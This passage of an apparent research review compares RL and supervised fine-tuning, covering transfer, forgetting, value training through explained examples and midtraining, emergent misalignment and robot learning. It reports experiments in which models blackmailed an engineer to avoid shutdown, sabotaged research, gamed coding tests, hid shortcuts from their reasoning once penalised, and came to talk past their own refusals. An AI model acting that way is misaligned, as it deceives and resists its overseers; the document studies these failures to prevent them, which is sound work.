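Worked reasoning might also help a model in subjects that the examples don't cover. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* with 20,480 mathematics problems and long solutions written by a larger model, keeping only those that reached the correct answer. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was much better at mathematics, but its scores in other areas had risen only a little or fallen. Earlier studies had stopped at about this point and concluded that SFT doesn't transfer.

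Ren and colleagues continued training for eight passes. On many of the tests, performance dipped early and then recovered to well above its original level. Responses grew very long early in training, as the model kept exploring dead ends, and later became shorter and more accurate. Clear signs of overtraining appeared only with sixteen passes and a learning rate that never decreased, and they were worst when that rate was also high.

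Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the same number and size of training steps, training on 2,500 examples eight times led to a score of 59.9% on a test of graduate-level science, while training on 20,000 examples once led to 46.8%. Variety still helped somewhat, since training on all 20,000 examples eight times led to 63.3%, although this took eight times as much computation.

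The choice of examples mattered at least as much as the length of training. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter model's scores after eight passes through different sets of about 20,000 examples.

| Examples | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
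| The same, final solutions only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Same problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| A number game with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

If the experiment had used only the human solutions, SFT would have appeared to damage everything, including mathematics. The number game is the most informative case because it resembles the card game and contains hardly any mathematical knowledge, yet training on it improved coding and science. The model probably learned general procedures from it, such as checking a result and backtracking from a failed attempt. A weaker model may copy only how these procedures look on the page. The smallest of four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test and kept writing very long responses.

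Training on the long solutions improved reasoning, but it also made the models comply with harmful requests more often, though none of the examples involved such requests. Training on the final solutions alone had a much smaller effect. Ren and colleagues looked for reasoning that led a model to comply, such as the claim that the information was "for educational purposes". They found it in 67.3% of responses after training on long reasoning, 31.0% after training on final solutions, and 6.3% before either. They suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways past obstacles and came to treat its own refusal as another obstacle. If so, the procedure transferred very well to a setting where it was unwanted.

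Ren and colleagues also ran RL on the same starting model and problems, with the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but the results on general abilities were mixed. They don't claim a general advantage for SFT, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and RL is sensitive to reward design. SFT also used a larger model's solutions, which were not part of the RL training.

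### Matching the amount of data

An RL run usually produces far more training text than an SFT data set contains. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen2.5-7B model wrote eight responses to each mathematics problem during RL, while ordinary SFT used one correct solution per problem. RL raised the model's average score on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. Ordinary SFT did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse on those twelve tests.

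Hou and colleagues then matched the SFT data to what the RL run had used, in three ways:

- One correct solution for each problem that the RL run had solved at least once, about 10,000 in all. This was less data than before, but it transferred better.
- As many correct solutions to each problem as the RL run had found, about 39,000. This brought SFT to slightly below RL on the tests outside mathematics.
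- As many responses as the RL run had written, right or wrong, about 138,000. SFT now did as well as RL or better.

When 90% of the 138,000 responses came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model, SFT transferred better than RL.

Hou and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from imitating 98,000 wrong solutions because many of them contain correct steps. They also had another model label the method used in each response, which produced a list of 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger data sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on these data sets used those methods more often and more successfully on questions outside mathematics.

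They support this with a theorem about a very small network. Each question has $K$ correct answers, and each answer has its own cue in the text. The demonstrations show one answer often and the others rarely, while the reward is the same for every correct answer. At test time only one cue appears, so only one answer is right. After RL, the chance of error is of order $K^{-3}$ whichever cue appears. SFT does equally well on answers that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the demonstrations for their question, but it is right at most half the time on answers that make up $1/K$ or less.

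The theorem's conditions are easier for RL than real training, because the network follows the exact average reward over all possible answers. A real RL run can reward a rare method only after the model happens to use it.

Some of the measured transfer may also have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained model 45.7%, and a model trained with ordinary SFT on the larger model's solutions 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the 1.1% probably means that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in most of the SFT model's responses. Part of RL's advantage on this test may therefore have been that its answers were easier to extract.

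In this experiment, a model trained to imitate the RL-trained model's responses transferred to new settings as well as the RL-trained model did, so imitation does not in itself prevent transfer. But most of the best data set came from RL, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could have done without the reward.

### The examples that RL skips

RL may also transfer well because of the examples it doesn't learn from. Most of the replies to Chu and colleagues used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of responses to each problem. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, then gets the weight

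$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If two of eight responses are right and earn a reward of 1, each right one gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time drops out in this way in about 85% of groups. SFT, by contrast, trains on every example, however far it is beyond the model.

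Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, attribute RL's advantage to this accidental selection. They worked with models that read images, mostly on naming the object in a photograph and locating an object from a description. They called a training example easy, medium or hard according to whether the starting model got all, some or none of eight attempts right, and ran SFT on each group separately. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on hard photographs lowered its accuracy on paintings and other artistic versions of the same objects by 14.07 percentage points, while training it on medium ones raised that accuracy by 1.35 points.

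Across four tests with unfamiliar kinds of images or descriptions, that model averaged 57.6% after SFT on all the examples, 59.5% after RL, and 60.4% after SFT on the medium examples alone. SFT on the easy and medium examples together did best. (Lu and colleagues give its average as 62.1%, but the four scores they report average 61.1%.)

That last result doesn't quite fit their explanation. RL makes no use of easy examples or hard ones, yet including the easy ones helped. The benefit seems to come from leaving out hard examples rather than from concentrating on medium ones. Hou and colleagues' first data set is consistent with this, since it left out the problems that the RL run had never solved. But selection by difficulty wouldn't have helped the Sokoban models, because the easy puzzles used the same four names for the moves as the hard ones. Sorting the examples also means scoring eight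 attempts at each, so the method still uses a reward to choose its examples.

Hard examples with correct labels did harm in one experiment, while wrong solutions helped in the other. One possible reason is that the model almost never gives the answers in hard examples by itself, whereas an RL-trained version of the same model wrote most of the responses in Hou and colleagues' best mixture.

### Keeping old skills and gaining new ones

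*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied the effect of who writes the responses a model is trained on, but it examined retention, or how well the model keeps skills it already has, rather than transfer. Good retention doesn't imply transfer, because a model that gets no further training has perfect retention and no transfer.

The navigation results of Chu and colleagues reflect both retention and transfer. Their starting model already got 80.8% of steps right with relative directions. The fall to 1.3% after SFT, the most dramatic result in the dispute, was therefore the loss of an old skill, while the rise to 91.8% after RL was a gain from training under the other rule. Ren and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by starting from models that hadn't yet had any instruction tuning and so had less to forget.

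Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and then tested it on unrelated tasks. They also included a robot model, a kind of learner with its own literature on this comparison. When RL and SFT had reached the same score on the new task, the RL-trained model had kept nearly all of its old skills and the SFT model had lost many. The best predictor of the loss was how far the trained model $\pi$ had moved from the original $\pi_0$ in its responses to the new task:

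$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71% in the language models.

A small example shows why RL tends to stay close. Suppose a question has three right answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and it is wrong the rest of the time. If training reinforces whichever right answers the model happens to write, the probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A teacher who always gives the third answer would move them to 0, 0 and 1. Both models are now always right, but the first is at a divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ from the original and the second at $\log 10 \approx 2.3$.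 Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the right answers from a model's own output leads to the closest model that is always right, and that RL ends up there too under certain conditions. (Their proof measures the divergence from the trained model to the original, which predicted forgetting slightly less well than the reverse.)

This could be because RL trains the model on its own responses, or because it trains on wrong responses as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations of these two factors on the science questions. The model forgot little when trained on its own responses, with or without the wrong ones, and forgot more when trained on responses from people or other models. One of the two methods that caused little forgetting amounts to repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers.

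SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model led to the same balance of learning and forgetting as RL. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the set of correct labels closest to the original model's behaviour, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. The source of the data mattered similarly for DAgger in the kart game.

A model that stays close to the original may keep its ability to follow instructions, and so do well under a new rule that its training never mentioned. This retention can look like better transfer. Lin and colleagues tested this explanation by penalising the SFT model for moving away from the original. The penalty helped with new rules, but less than varied prompts did, so staying close is only part of the explanation.

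### When checking is easier than doing

Another explanation is that solutions to this task are easier to check than to find. Four different card values, with four operations and brackets, can make 7,680 formulas, and finding one that equals 24 may take a long search. Checking a formula takes only three steps of arithmetic, and a model that can have its attempts checked doesn't need a teacher to show it how to search.

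Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, compared two ways of using people's choices between pairs of summaries to train a language model to summarise online posts. One method trained the language model directly on those choices. The other first trained a reward model on the same choices, then had the language model write 25 summaries of each post and trained it on the ones that the reward model ranked best and worst. The second method produced better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o, even though both used the same human data, starting model and training algorithm.

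That is puzzling, because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the choices it learned from. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same result if training is perfect and the two networks can represent the same set of rewards.

They then tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of posts hardly changed the results, though it should have helped if extra samples simply made training easier. The reward model's advantage also remained when all the summaries came from one model, which counts against the explanation that it benefited from a wide range of data. The remaining explanation was that learning to judge summaries is easier than learning to write them. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the writing model picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size.

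This is a version of Ng and Russell's argument that a reward is the most succinct definition of a task. Swamy and colleagues add an unstated condition, which is that simplicity helps only if a network needs fewer examples to learn a simpler function, because a network of a given size can represent as many policies as rewards. They give reasons to think that neural networks do. However, their main comparison used the same kind of post in training and testing, so it explains why RL might learn a task better but is weaker evidence about new settings.

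Ease of checking also can't explain all of the results that began the dispute. It is consistent with the card game result, where RL gained 3.5 percentage points under the new rule with text input. But RL made a larger gain of 11 points in text navigation, where a turn is hard to check without knowing the right one. The program could score each turn because it had the expert's route. SFT also used the expert's turns, but the RL model wrote its own responses and got a second try when it was wrong.

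## Experiments on language models: values and conduct

In the card game, a program could check the answer, but when the lesson is how to behave, even a perfect example doesn't establish what the lesson was. A model that declines to blackmail an engineer may have learned to avoid blackmail, to avoid harming people, or just to ignore emails of that kind. The delivery robot's demonstrations were ambiguous in the same way because its teacher always took the right-hand aisle. With a language model, though, a developer can try to resolve the ambiguity by explaining the lesson in words, either inside the examples or in documents that the model trains on first.

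### Declining, and saying why

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, the model handled a company's email and read that an engineer was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train misconduct out of Claude. The researchers used three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

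They first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas very similar to those in the test, selected about 10,000 responses in which the model did nothing wrong, and used supervised fine-tuning to teach Sonnet 4 to reproduce them. The rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. They then generated responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to act openly and to follow established rules even while arguing against them, and removed this instruction before training. The model declined to misbehave in both sets of responses, but it wrote more about its ethical obligations when given the instruction. Training on the best of these sets reduced the rate to about 3%.

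The two sets probably differed in more than the reasons given. A sample response written without the instruction also states that sabotage would compromise the model's integrity, but more briefly. The sample written with the instruction includes a plan to raise the problem through proper channels, so the better examples may have shown better actions as well as better explanations.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples that looked much less like the test. In these, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. For instance, a power grid security engineer asks how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval. The model's answers follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's specification of how the model should behave and why. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

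| Examples used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as a data set 28 times larger. The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score for misconduct on an older version of a broader automated assessment. The broader measure matters because good results on the narrower tests may not carry over to other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5,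 which never trained on those dilemmas.

The drop in misconduct came mostly from the content of the responses, and the unfamiliar format of giving advice had little effect without it. In the last step of preparing the data, a fresh copy of Claude compared each response with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left this step out, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training at all. Leaving out a step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%.

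Most of these experiments used SFT because it was quicker to run. Kutasov and colleagues say that the same prompts had similar effects in RL when the rewards matched the conduct they wanted, but they give no figures.

The researchers do report one experiment that varied only the settings in which the model earned its reward. Claude's existing RL training for harmlessness consisted mostly of plain conversations. They added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions to some of these, leaving the user's request unchanged. Although the tools were of no use for the request, the model improved somewhat faster on the three tests, which do require tools. Varied prompts had similarly helped the SFT-trained Sokoban models.

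### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) moved the reasons from the examples into separate documents. Their method adds a stage called midtraining between a model's first training, on general text, and its usual fine-tuning on examples. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its specification.

Li and colleagues began with a toy case, using conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is affordable, because it is American, or just for its taste. The researchers wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese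 conversations.

The first model then preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the same values more weakly.

For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be a note from the teacher explaining why they kept right. The two models were trained on the same examples with the same method, so the difference in what they learned must have come from the documents.

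Li and colleagues then tested the method on a dilemma like one Anthropic had used, in which a model working as an email agent learns that the company may replace it. Their specification for this case explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model that knows little about its situation shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning example was a single question and answer, without tools. The table gives the rate of misconduct for two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

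| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is the stricter comparison, because its examples also contained reasons. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, as in deliberative alignment, an existing method. This did much worse than the combined method on Qwen2.5, but only 7 percentage points worse on Qwen3.

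The gap on Qwen3 can also disappear when there are many examples. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With few examples, the documents helped a great deal. On Qwen3, a midtrained model needed about a tenth as many examples with reasoning to do as well as a model trained without the documents, not counting the documents themselves. With many examples, both approaches brought misconduct close to zero. Either the examples had already taught everything the documents could add, or the test was too easy to reveal a difference. Li and colleagues say that harder tests are needed.

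Another midtraining experiment compared three ways of writing a specification with the same five rules. One version gave only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and the third broke each rule into many detailed subrules, at about the same length as the explanations. The explanations and the subrules both led to less misconduct than the rules alone.

The models reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify doing harm most often when given bare rules. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. An explanation leaves less room for a convenient reading of a rule, because the reading must also fit the rule's purpose. But subrules helped too, which suggests that part of the problem with bare rules is that they lack detail.

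### When a few examples disagree

The cheese conversations fit both explanations, but real fine-tuning data may well contain examples that conflict with the specification. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, which gives priority to the qualified crews with the fewest voyages that year and never mentions cost. The other described clerks who maximise profit by picking the cheapest crew.

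The main model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters. After midtraining it on 190 million tokens, the researchers trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. They then gave it cases in which the two led to different choices. In another version, they replaced 164 of the training examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite aim.

| Aim in the documents | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that follow the documents |
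|---|---|---|
| Charter | All fit both aims | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All fit both aims | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

The first and third rows confirm the cheese result with a much larger model. The other two show that a few contrary examples can undo it, because the other 98% of the examples didn't train the model to favor one aim over the other. A few unusual levels also made a large difference in CoinRun, but those levels favored the goal the designers wanted, while the contrary examples here favored a different one.

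The two charter-trained models were hard to tell apart in ordinary conversation, where both knew the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate. But one followed it in 90% of cases and the other in 13%, so asking a model about its values is a poor way to predict whether it will act on them.

A specification is also supposed to cover situations that no example shows. To test this, Baines and colleagues used examples that consistently followed the charter but never required two of its seven clauses, which appeared only in the documents. The model followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model midtrained on unrelated text. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank further when the documents described the two clauses without any worked cases, so part of it had come from examples inside the documents rather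 than from the description.

In another test, the documents described an imaginary version of Python with eight unusual rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. Fine-tuning on programs that used four of the rules made the models follow those four more often and the other four less often. A model trained on examples of only some rules may learn that the others don't apply.

Anthropic's results with documents are more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues report that a large collection of documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI characters, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later RL for harmlessness, but that RL rewarded the conduct the documents described, so it didn't test what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. Baines and colleagues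 ran most of their conditions only once, and they had to rely on public descriptions of midtraining, so companies may have better methods.

### Rewards for bad advice

Training a model on bad examples in one subject can also make it behave badly in others. Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. GPT-4o trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct answers in the same subjects had no such effect.

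Wang and colleagues then replaced the examples with a reward. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own answers in four of these subjects, and a second model gave high scores to wrong ones. As o3-mini learned to earn the reward, it too began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

The reward encouraged wrong answers in one subject, as its designers intended. It didn't reward malice elsewhere, so the spread was a failure of generalisation and not a second flaw in the reward. The finding also rules out one explanation of the earlier results, which is that a model learning to imitate the words of example responses might pick up the bad character of whoever wrote them. A reward is only a number, so it contains no words to imitate. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misconduct must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has some representation of a malicious character.

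Researchers found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned versions. After o3-mini was trained with rewards for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a different character, such as a "bad boy".

The two kinds of training differed when Wang and colleagues repeated both experiments on models that had never had safety training. The lack of safety training made no real difference to how far misconduct spread from examples, but it made the models trained with rewards substantially worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in RL because it writes the responses that it then learns from. If so, the difference comes from who generated the data, as it did for forgetting in the previous section. However,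 they trained GPT-4o on examples and o3-mini with rewards, so we can't tell from this study which signal spreads misconduct further.

Good conduct can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of RL that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. On 44 of 53 tests of conduct, including tests of deception and reward hacking, their model did better than one that had the same amount of RL without this addition. The model improved on tests unrelated to health even when all the added conversations were about health, and it improved on health tests even when the added conversations left out health and science.

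The model trained in this way was also harder to corrupt. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice damaged its conduct outside medicine far less than it damaged that of a model that had had no RL. The protection may therefore have come from RL in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI didn't train a model on examples of the same traits, so we don't know whether imitation would have spread them as widely.

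### Permission to cheat

In those experiments, the researchers deliberately rewarded wrong answers. Developers can also reward bad conduct by accident if they misspecify the reward. For example, a model trained to write a program that passes a set of tests might learn to pass by making the program quit before the tests run. This would earn the same reward as an honest solution.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to exploit tests in RL also began to sabotage safety research, pretend to share their trainers' aims and reason about harmful goals. Telling the models in the training prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable largely prevented this other misconduct, although the models still cheated on the tests. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

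In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated both findings outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then scored worse on a set of ten measures of misconduct, which included chances to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also cheated, but their misconduct scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

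The reward and the tricks were the same with and without the prompt. One explanation is that general text links cheating with bad character, so a model that learns to cheat takes on other traits of a cheater. If the prompt permits cheating, then cheating is weaker evidence of bad character. Another possibility is that the model associates what it has learned with the prompt and behaves differently when the prompt is absent. Both explanations fit a result from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training on well-behaved responses reduced misconduct more when the responses followed an instruction to stop at nothing. Under the first explanation, behaving well despite such an instruction is stronger evidence of good character than behaving well without it.

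Inoculation prompting doesn't always work. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit from it in the models tested. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't cause broad misconduct, so there was none for inoculation to prevent. Even where the technique works, the model still cheats, so the developer has to fix the reward.

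An inoculation prompt also has to be present throughout the RL run. Jose and Stastny tested whether midtraining could give the same protection in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model adopted this view by every measure of belief they tried. It spoke well of reward hacking, held to its view in debates and approved of its own hacks. But the documents made its misconduct worse after RL. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without any protection.

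Documents did work when they linked cheating to something new. In a control experiment, the documents described reward-hacking models as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it justified actions this way more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. This may be why midtraining worked so well for cheese and for an invented charter, which had few rival associations.

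### Penalising what the model writes

If reasons matter so much, developers might want to reward good reasoning and penalise bad reasoning directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty meant for taking shortcuts to the reasoning that the model wrote before its answers as well.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the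 end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause. However, both figures come from a small run that was not part of any released model. The model could avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and the second was evidently easier to learn. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for separating such causes more generally, by measuring which pressures in RL make a trait more common.

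The Google case is consistent with the results from *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov and colleagues had switched off the model's private reasoning, and the reasons in their examples were part of the answer shown to the user. Their examples also paired good reasons with good conduct, whereas the penalty in the Google case discouraged the model from admitting to bad conduct. Li and colleagues see an advantage in midtraining because it can improve a model's reasoning without training on that reasoning, which might then remain a more accurate record for people who monitor the model.

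### The same task taught both ways

Of these studies, the one by Baines and colleagues comes closest to a controlled comparison of reward and examples. They trained copies of one midtrained model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, to assign crews in cases where the charter and profit led to the same choice. One copy imitated the correct choices, while another made its own choices and earned a reward for correct ones. Neither wrote out any reasoning.

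They then tested both copies on cases where the aims conflicted. In the copy trained on examples, the charter documents raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points compared with a model trained on unrelated documents. In the copy trained with the reward, the documents raised it by only 8 points, and the model mostly chose the cheaper crew. A version that did write out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheaper crew.

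The reward did not favor either aim. One possible reason for the result is that comparing prices is easier than applying a list of clauses. A model that makes its own choices will then often reach the right answer by comparing prices, and RL reinforces whatever led to that answer. Imitation gives the model the right answer whether or not it could have found it on its own.

An earlier study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, points the other way. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a small Claude model on documents that described Claude either as prone to reward hacking or as never doing it. The rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. Later training weakened both effects, but SFT tended to weaken them more than RL did. Hu and colleagues think this is because SFT trains the model on responses from an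 outside source, while RL trains it on its own responses, which the documents have already influenced. Their SFT examples covered general conduct and were not specifically related to the documents, whereas each example in the crew task fitted the charter. Whether reward or imitation better preserves a stated value may therefore depend on how closely the later training matches that value.

The other studies provide little evidence about which signal transfers better, because they used different models for the two signals, tested only one signal, or reported no figures for the second. They provide stronger evidence about stated reasons, because the cheese, charter and inoculation experiments each kept the form of the signal fixed and changed only the accompanying explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* provides weaker evidence on this point, since its better explanations came with responses that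 were better overall.

Most of this work comes from companies testing their own models. Anthropic tested Claude, OpenAI tested GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Google tested a Gemini model. These companies can run experiments that outsiders can't, but they choose the tests and decide what to publish. Li and colleagues, who work with or at Anthropic, at least used other companies' open models, which anyone can retrain. The two outside studies confirmed that an explanation can change what a model learns from the same examples or the same reward. They also found the failures. In one case, 164 contrary examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. In another, a model defended its new belief in debate but didn't act on it after further training.

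## Robots and driving: tests and experience on the road

Unlike a language model naming the next move in Sokoban, a robot arm must also carry out the action it chooses, and the object may slip or the gripper may close too soon. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested, entirely in simulation, whether the advantage Chu and colleagues had found for RL in language models would also appear in a robot arm.

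### One arm, trained two ways

Liu and colleagues used OpenVLA, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a movement of the robot arm. The task was to pick up an object from a table and put it on a plate. The model did badly at first, so they trained it on 140 demonstrations. They then trained one copy on 16,000 more, generated by a motion-planning program. Using up to 64,000 brought no further improvement. The other copy practised by itself, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for putting it in place. Both copies trained with 16 objects, 16 tables and varied positions, and their policies were fixed during testing.

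The table shows average success rates across 15 tests. The last two columns give each average as a share of the same copy's success rate in the training setting.

| What changed | Demonstrations | Reward | Share kept, demonstrations | Share kept, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 94% | – | – |
| Visuals (5 tests) | 64% | 77% | 82% | 82% |
| Objects, receptacles or wording (7 tests) | 54% | 73% | 69% | 78% |
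| Positions and movement (3 tests) | 40% | 78% | 51% | 83% |
| All 15 tests | 55% | 75% | 70% | 80% |

With new tables or distracting textures, both copies lost the same share of their success, so the reward-trained copy did better only because it had learned the original task better. It transferred much better when the physical situation changed. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, the reward-trained copy succeeded 80% of the time, against 34% for the other copy. When the object jumped to a new place during the attempt, it succeeded 75% of the time, against 29%.

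A likely reason is that the demonstrations showed no recovery from mistakes. After a failed grasp, the copy trained on them carried on as if it were holding the object, a case of the compounding errors that theory predicts for cloning. The reward-trained copy had missed and dropped many objects during training, and its movements had covered far more of the workspace. The two copies therefore differed in the source of their data as well as in their training signal, and Liu and colleagues didn't train a third copy on recordings of the reward-trained arm to separate the two effects.

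Better use of the demonstrations also narrowed the gap. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) repeated the experiment in the same simulator. They used only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped training early, yet their demonstration-trained copy did better than the one in the original experiment. It averaged 62% in the changed settings, compared with 77% for their reward-trained copy. The difference was small when the visuals changed (74% and 76%) but large when positions and movement changed (46% and 82%).

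Poyarkov and colleagues then combined the two signals, with half the usual amount of practice. The table gives success rates in the changed settings.

| Training, with 1 million steps of practice | Positions and movement | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 67% | 64% |
| Reward, starting from the copied policy | 51% | 69% |
| Reward, with a penalty for departing from the copied policy | 79% | 77% |

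The arm that started from the copied policy and the arm with the penalty used the same demonstrations, but only the first kept the copied policy's weakness in unfamiliar positions. The penalty was strong at first and fell to zero over the first 300,000 steps. These figures come from one or two training runs each, and the results depended heavily on the penalty's strength. At a sixth of the best strength, the arm averaged 52%, worse than with no penalty.

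Neither study used a physical robot, and Liu and colleagues call testing on one a crucial next step. A real arm would need a way to detect success, and someone would have to put the object back after each of many thousands of failures. Jang and colleagues used a real arm, but they were testing an inferred constraint, so we can learn little from their study about how reward and demonstration compare.

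### Skilled drivers with the wrong conventions

A simulated car can practise among copies of itself, a method called self-play. This works well in chess, where a strong move is strong against anyone, but drivers also have to share conventions. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both pull over to their own right or both to their own left, and otherwise they crash. A policy that meets only its own copies earns the full reward under either convention, so more practice with them wouldn't reveal a problem. But if it has settled on the left, it will crash whenever it meets a person who keeps right.

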